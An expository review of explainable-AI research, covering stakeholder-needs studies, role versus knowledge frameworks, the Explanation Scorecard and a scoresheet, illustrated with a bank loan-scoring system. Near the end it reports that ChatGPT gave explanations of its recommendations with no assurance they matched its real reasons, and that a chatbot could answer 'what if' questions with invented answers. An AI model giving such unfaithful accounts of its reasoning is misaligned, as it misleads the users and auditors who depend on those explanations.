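Hoffman and colleagues compare their results with two studies from 2020. In the first, Hepenstal and McNeish gave a focus group of 12 professionals, both developers and users, scenarios involving different AI systems and asked what they would need explained. The group raised the data, appropriate trust, the AI's limitations, how to verify and validate it, and who would be responsible. This matches the interviews well. But developers and users stressed different things, which somewhat supports using stakeholder groups. In the second, Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM to explore how needs vary with the kind of AI application. Designers know a lot about users, but their reports are second-hand. According to Hoffman and colleagues, both teams ended up preferring roles to stakeholder categories.

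Umm-e-Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability*, interviewed 14 machine-learning practitioners from 11 companies. To understand their own models, these practitioners often used SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction. They usually adapted explanations for other people to the audience, and often said that communicating with non-technical people was difficult. The study could not show whether adapting the explanations helped the people who received them.

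Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study covering more jobs, *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*. They interviewed 71 people in 10 private organisations for about 45 minutes each. All of them built or used large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. They included engineers, designers, product managers, legal and risk staff, and end-users. The most common need was to know the design decisions behind the LLM (53%), followed by the system's rationale for an output (47%), basic explanations of LLMs (24%) and the limits of LLMs (22%).

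The second figure counts against the claim that people mainly want global explanations, since a rationale for an output is local. Balayn and colleagues found that people's needs varied with their role, but also with their prior knowledge and whom they worked with. Developers, researchers and quality assessors often asked for technical information, while designers and product managers stressed what customers should be told.

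Their percentages deserve caution. They report several needs at 2%, but one person out of 71 would be 1.4% and two would be 2.8%, so the percentages must be based on fewer people. Every end-user in their chart wanted to know who had created the LLM, yet only 2% of participants overall did, so the chart probably includes only one end-user. The study provides good evidence that needs vary widely across an organisation, but only weak evidence about what any particular role wants.

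Interview studies of this kind can miss needs that participants don't know they have. Balayn and colleagues also found that some people deploying AI did not know what harm it could cause, and so could not ask for information about it. Many items that earlier research had identified as important never came up. Participants also described information they needed for their work without thinking of it as "explainability". Balayn and colleagues conclude that transparency obligations should not be based on perceived needs alone. The same would apply to desirements, since a loan officer who has never heard of biased training data won't wish for a report on it.

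A larger sample doesn't necessarily show how needs differ between roles. *"Good" XAI Design* examined how 87 end-users responded to recommended properties of explanations in everyday scenarios, and found that they valued comprehensibility most. Because all 87 took part as end-users, the result can't show whether buyers or trainers would agree.

### Knowledge and goals instead of roles

Harini Suresh and three colleagues at MIT proposed a more radical change in *Beyond expertise and roles*, six months before the Playbook preprint. They object that a role combines what a person knows with what they need. A category such as "model consumer" can include both a doctor and a patient, who know very different amounts about medicine. A person's needs can also change as they become familiar with a system, even if their role stays the same. Hoffman and colleagues do not cite the paper in 2023, although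 it anticipates much of their case against fixed groups.

Suresh and colleagues describe people by three kinds of knowledge, which are formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (how to use the tools) and personal (lived experience and values). A person may have each kind of knowledge about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting, which makes nine combinations. They describe needs separately, in a hierarchy of three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. The middle level has seven objectives, such as improving a model, justifying an action to someone else, or contesting a decision. The bottom level has five tasks, such as assessing whether a prediction is reliable, and the same task can serve several objectives.

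P6 is easier to describe this way than by job title. P6 wanted to decide how much weight to give a tool's output and to justify the result to a superior, and knew enough analysis to check the answer independently. A lawyer might also have to justify the result but lack that knowledge, and would then need a different explanation. The framework also covers Bob, the rejected loan applicant, who may know nothing about machine learning but knows his own finances, and whose objective is to contest a decision. Suresh and colleagues would add the social setting to his explanation. They argue that an account of a loan model is incomplete if it mentions skewed data but not why the data are skewed, for instance because of redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

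Suresh and colleagues built the framework from the literature and tested it by coding 58 papers about interpretability systems or their users. Instrumental knowledge of machine learning appeared in 23 of the papers and personal knowledge of it in only two, so the framework is useful for finding neglected users. It does not show that two people with the same knowledge and objective would be satisfied with the same explanation, which could only be learned by asking them. Roles also have a practical advantage, because a bank already knows which of its staff are loan officers and which are auditors but would have to find out what each of them knows. A designer can reasonably start by guessing people's objectives from their roles, but still has to ask what they know, because roles are a poor guide to knowledge.

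## Designing explanations for people in different roles

Hoffman and colleagues don't expect developers to act on every entry in the Playbook for every system. They are more definite about the access requirements, most of which they think an organisation could implement directly as policies:

- Developers would have to involve experienced practitioners, for example by having them comment on the explanations a prototype gives.
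- The finished product would have to include a link for sending questions to its developers or engineers. Users could also name the developers they would like to consult.
- The instructional material would have to include a short account of how the system works, which XAI systems often lack.

Under the second policy, a loan officer puzzled by a score could send the application and her question straight to the data team. Hoffman and colleagues want her to get an answer quickly. They don't discuss the staff time this requires, and answering a few questions a week from each of forty officers would take up a good part of somebody's job. The data team may also give guarded answers. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez suggest recording how fast developers are likely to respond and whether they might be reluctant to reveal a weakness in the system.

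The proposals on procurement are less developed. Interviewees wanted contracts to require systems integration, and they wanted procurement staff to be trained in usability and assessment. P2 asked how to get AI into the requirements documents. Hoffman and colleagues agree that government procurement rules seem inadequate for AI, but they mostly respond with more questions, such as how to create standards for evaluating these systems.

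One interviewee described a usable threshold: if a novice can't perform 85% of the key tasks on the first test, nobody will adopt the system. A bank could set a similar requirement for explanations, such as that after a day's training, loan officers must pick out at least 16 of 20 test applications on which the score is unreliable. The bank could then pass or fail a vendor on whether officers can tell when to distrust the score. The test should include experienced officers as well as recruits, because P14 had seen novices outperform experts who were used to the old system.

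### The cognitive tutorial and AIQ

A tutorial can meet some of the desirements without changing the AI system. Mueller and Klein (2011), in *Improving Users' Mental Models of Intelligent Software Tools*, described a "cognitive tutorial" for a causal analysis toolkit. They intended it for end-users, but Hoffman and colleagues think it would work for other stakeholders, who could choose the modules they need. In their account, the modules cover:

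- the data that trained the system
- how the system represents its problem, and its algorithms
- interviews with developers and trainers about incidents that stretched the system
- interviews with adopters about usability and performance
- users' notes on troubleshooting

The bank's buyer might start with the first and fourth modules, and a loan officer with the last. The interviews and notes partly replace access to people, since the bank can share one developer's account of a strange case with every officer. But a new system has no adopters to interview, so the bank could only complete these modules after a trial and would have to revise them whenever the system changed.

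In the exercises, learners do some of the explaining. In one kind, they read a scenario and choose between alternative solutions. In another, they look for errors or misinterpretations in the exercise. In a third, they construct a plan or model of the situation and compare it with an expert's. In the last, they get a question about how the system operates that they can answer only by using it, which Hoffman and colleagues call a "back door" approach. For example, a loan officer might have to find out whether the length of an applicant's credit history matters more for large loans than for small ones. She would need to vary both credit history and loan size, which would keep her from testing only small loans.

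Mueller later supervised a doctoral thesis on a tutorial of this type, Linja's *EXPLICIT RULE LEARNING* (2023). The tutorial used cards that state a rule about when a system goes wrong, followed by practice with feedback. Four studies concerned a classifier of handwritten digits, and a fifth concerned Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" mode, with problems taken from drivers' reports on social media. In the tests, participants had to predict what the system would do, which is a better test of a mental model than asking them whether the tutorial was helpful. Linja argues that rules supported by examples prepare people for new situations better than examples alone.

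The tutorial is part of a set of tools called AIQ, for "Artificial Intelligence Quotient". In *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, Klein (2020) lists AIQ under training, as a way to help people operate AI systems. According to ShadowBox Training's *AIQ* page, a team led by Klein is building the suite for developers, end users, trainers and policymakers. Besides the tutorial, the page lists a set of explainability scales and a scorecard.

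The scales cover trust, satisfaction with explanations, the quality of the explanations, and the quality of the user's mental model. Klein describes scoring the mental model by the percentage of concepts, relations and propositions in the user's explanation that also appear in an expert's. Taken literally, this would give a score of 100% to an officer who made a single correct statement, so an evaluator would also need to check how much of the expert's account the officer left out.

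### The Explanation Scorecard

The scorecard began as a tool for the DARPA programme. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021), in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*, presented it as a way to appraise and compare how XAI systems help users explain things to themselves. The Playbook's five authors published a revised version, the Explanation Scorecard, in May 2023 in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023). Below its seven levels is a null level, at which the user has no explanatory material and can only guess. The loan examples here are illustrative, apart from the rule at Level 4:

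1. **Surface features.** The user sees what the system looked at. The loan officer's screen lists income, debt and length of credit history, with a weight for each.
2. **Instances of success.** The user sees cases the system got right, such as applicants with high scores who repaid.
3. **Instances of failure.** The user sees cases it got wrong, such as applicants with high scores who defaulted.
4. **AI reasoning.** The user sees the decision rule. One rule that the team quotes from work by Hind and colleagues calls a loan application good if it has at least 23 satisfactory trades, an external risk estimate of at least 70 and a revolving burden below 63.
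5. **Diagnosis of failures.** The user learns why the system went wrong, for example because it treated a farmer's yearly income as if it arrived monthly.
6. **Exploration.** The user sees how changes to a case would affect the result, for example by entering a smaller loan.
7. **Interactive adaptation.** The user gives feedback that improves the system and its explanations, while the user's own mental model improves too.

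A system receives the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches, even if it does not provide the levels below. The scale is ordinal, so Level 6 is not twice as good as Level 3.

The levels are ordered by how much an explanation helps people reason about the system. If the officer knows only that a short credit history lowers the score, the system could be using many different rules. A failure lets her reject some of them, while successful cases fit most of them. Levels 4 and 5 give her reasons, and at Levels 6 and 7 she can test her own ideas. The team drew on experiments in which people remembered material better after processing its meaning, and on research into tutoring software, which found that effective tutors help learners compare cases.

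The Scorecard's levels don't depend on who an explanation is for, because the team assumes that everyone who works with a system has to make sense of it. A developer's chart of feature weights and an officer's plain list of factors would both be Level 1. The Scorecard complements the Playbook, which gives no way to judge how much a particular explanation helps people make sense of a system.

The two tools don't fit together perfectly. No level of the Scorecard covers where the training data came from, although interest in the data was among the better-supported findings from the interviews. The highest-level rule can also overrate a system. One loan system in the team's survey uses a template to tell an applicant who earns $30,000 that they would have got the loan with an income of $45,000. This helps a rejected applicant like Bob, but it is one fixed sentence, and he can't explore anything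 with it. The team still placed the system at Level 6, above any system that diagnoses its own failures.

### Scoring 34 systems

To try out the Scorecard, the team searched for articles on explainable AI and found 165. They discarded reviews, opinion pieces and articles that were really about formal interpretability, and kept only those with examples of machine-generated explanations. This left 33 articles covering 34 systems. They say they limited the search to 2019–2021, but the published list includes articles dated 2016 and 2022.

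Two authors first scored the systems independently and agreed about 50% of the time. They had trouble deciding, for instance, what counted as a "success" when a system only reported how many people liked a film. Discussion raised agreement to 70%. A third author then scored the systems, and the team dropped its assumption that each level must include the ones below. After further changes to scores and definitions, agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 70% to 87%, and a final discussion brought it to 100%.

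The final figure shows only that three colleagues could resolve their disagreements, though the team calls the exercise an empirical validation. They revised the definitions to fit the same systems they were scoring, and they knew each other's views. A proper check would have new raters apply the finished Scorecard to new systems without conferring. The initial 50% agreement is more informative but not especially high, since two raters assigning levels at random, in the proportions of the final list, would agree about 24% of the time.

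The final scores may also still be somewhat inconsistent. Two image systems have nearly identical descriptions, but one is at Level 6 and the other at Level 7. Both show maps of the important regions and let the user mark which retrieved images belong to a class.

Adding up the individual scores in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* gives this distribution:

| Level | Systems |
|---|---|
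| 1. Surface features | 9 |
| 2. Instances of success | 3 |
| 3. Instances of failure | 2 |
| 4. AI reasoning | 6 |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | 0 |
| 6. Exploration | 12 |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | 2 |

The team's summary is hard to match to this list. It gives four systems at Level 1 and five at Level 6 for the two largest categories of application, classification and decision-making, but those numbers are right only for each category separately, not for the two combined. In the conclusion, the team counts 11 reports at Levels 6 and 7, whereas the list has 14 systems from 13 reports. The correct totals make the team's case for progress look slightly better. Early in the DARPA programme, five of the 11 systems had offered nothing above Level 1. However, the two samples differ too much for a firm comparison, and a system can reach Level 6 with very little explanation, as the template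 for loan applicants shows.

No users took part in the test, so it could not show whether higher levels help anyone. The team leaves open whether the levels affect users' trust or improve their mental models, and suggests experiments that vary the level and measure the results. Such experiments would fill a large gap, since only 11 of the original 165 articles reported experiments with human participants.

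### A loan officer and a buyer

The table combines the two tools for the loan-scoring system. It takes some of the Playbook's entries for end-users and procurement staff, and shows what a loan officer and the bank's buyer would get from explanations at three levels.

| | Loan officer | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Playbook entries | Why the system gave this output; help with troubleshooting; freedom to "poke around" | Training data and their fit with the bank's own; biases and limits |
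| Level 1 | The factors that lowered this applicant's score | The factors the model uses in general, including any, such as postcode, that could stand in for ethnicity |
| Level 3 | Similar applicants whom the system scored highly and who defaulted | Kinds of borrower for whom the model has often been wrong |
| Level 6 | Whether a smaller loan would change the result | How scores respond when the buyer alters some of the bank's own rural applications |
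| Only from a person or the data | Whether an odd score is a fault in the system; circumstances missing from the file | Where the training data came from and who checked them; how the product has worked at another bank |

Level 3 is harder to provide in lending than it looks from the table. A bank learns which approved applicants default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. An officer who sees only defaults may conclude that the system approves too many people, when it may also be turning away many good customers. The bank could find those mistakes in records from a lender that accepted similar people, but not in an explanation of the model.

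The last row matters most for the buyer. The buyer might notice by experimenting with a Level 6 tool that seasonal incomes produce strange scores, but would still need the training records, or an engineer willing to discuss them, to find out why.

The timing of explanations also matters. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues warn that "what if" comparisons may help only people who already know how the system normally behaves, and that examples of failure can make people distrust the system if they don't understand the failures. The bank could therefore train officers on ordinary cases and explained failures before giving them the Level 6 tool. At work, an officer is most likely to want an explanation when something surprises her, so the screen might show one only on request.

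Some evidence also supports showing reasons without the answer. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Gajos and Mamykina on nutrition choices. Participants who saw the AI's explanation but not its recommendation made better decisions and learned more than those who saw the recommendation, with or without an explanation. A bank could try this by showing the loan officer the main factors and asking for her judgement before revealing the score. Loan officers have less time and more experience than experimental participants, so the bank would have to test whether the benefit carries over.

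### Newer design methods

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) design an explanation by asking who needs it, what they need explained and how to deliver it. They distinguish four groups: developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and the people subject to decisions. Bob, who has no row in the Playbook, belongs to the last group. Designers then decide whether the explanation should be local or global and whether it should cover the system's behaviour or its internal mechanism. They also consider how much access to the model it requires and what resources it takes to run. They can deliver it through numbers, visuals, text or interactive tools. For Bob, the method suggests a plain-language account of what would have changed the decision.

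In an imaginary example, Dhar and colleagues design an explanation for a busy clinician who needs to know why a hospital's model has flagged a heart-failure patient as likely to be readmitted within 30 days. They choose SHAP and display each factor's estimated contribution as a ranked bar chart, which would be Level 1 on the Explanation Scorecard. The clinician may need nothing more, but the example shows that careful attention to a role doesn't necessarily produce an explanation that supports much reasoning. Dhar and colleagues describe their matches between methods and groups as starting points, and these aren't always consistent. They recommend interactive tools for operators and subjects in their table, but for developers, validators and skilled operators in the text.

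Winikoff and colleagues object that the Explanation Scorecard reduces a system to a single number. Their scoresheet records separately whether users can reach developers and trusted experts, whether the training data are available, and whether anyone has explained how the system works and how well. It also lists the questions the system can answer, such as "why?", "why not?" and "what if?". They drew the items on access to people from the Playbook interviews. Like the Scorecard, the scoresheet doesn't sort its items by stakeholder, but it tells evaluators to identify the stakeholders, their goals and the risks before starting.

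Winikoff and colleagues suggest that a bank could use the scoresheet to specify what a new loan system must explain. This would give the system's buyer something close to the procurement standard Hoffman and colleagues were looking for. So far, only Winikoff and colleagues have used the scoresheet, to assess six existing systems.

The scoresheet's most important addition is "veracity", meaning whether an explanation reflects the system's real reasons. Winikoff and colleagues propose testing this by looking for two cases with different outcomes where the explanation of one mentions only features that both share. If the bank's system rejects Bob and approves Alice, but explains Bob's rejection only by his income and debt, which are the same as Alice's, then something else must have made the difference.

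This matters particularly for chatbots, which seem well suited to interviewees who described learning through dialogue. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a visit to a city and then to explain its recommendations. They expected poor results, but it gave a wide range of explanations. They knew of no steps taken to make these explanations match the actual reasons for the recommendations, and concluded that users could not rely on them. The Explanation Scorecard would not reveal this problem because its levels are based on the kind of explanation, not its accuracy, so a chatbot could reach Level 6 by answering every "what if" question with invented answers.

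A loan officer could check some of those answers by asking the chatbot how a smaller loan would change the score and then running the smaller loan through the system. Researchers could test whether the conversations improve understanding or only confidence by having one group of officers question a chatbot while another reads a fixed explanation. Both groups would then predict the system's scores for new applications and say how sure they were. If the chatbot group were more confident but no more accurate, the bank would be better off with the fixed explanation.
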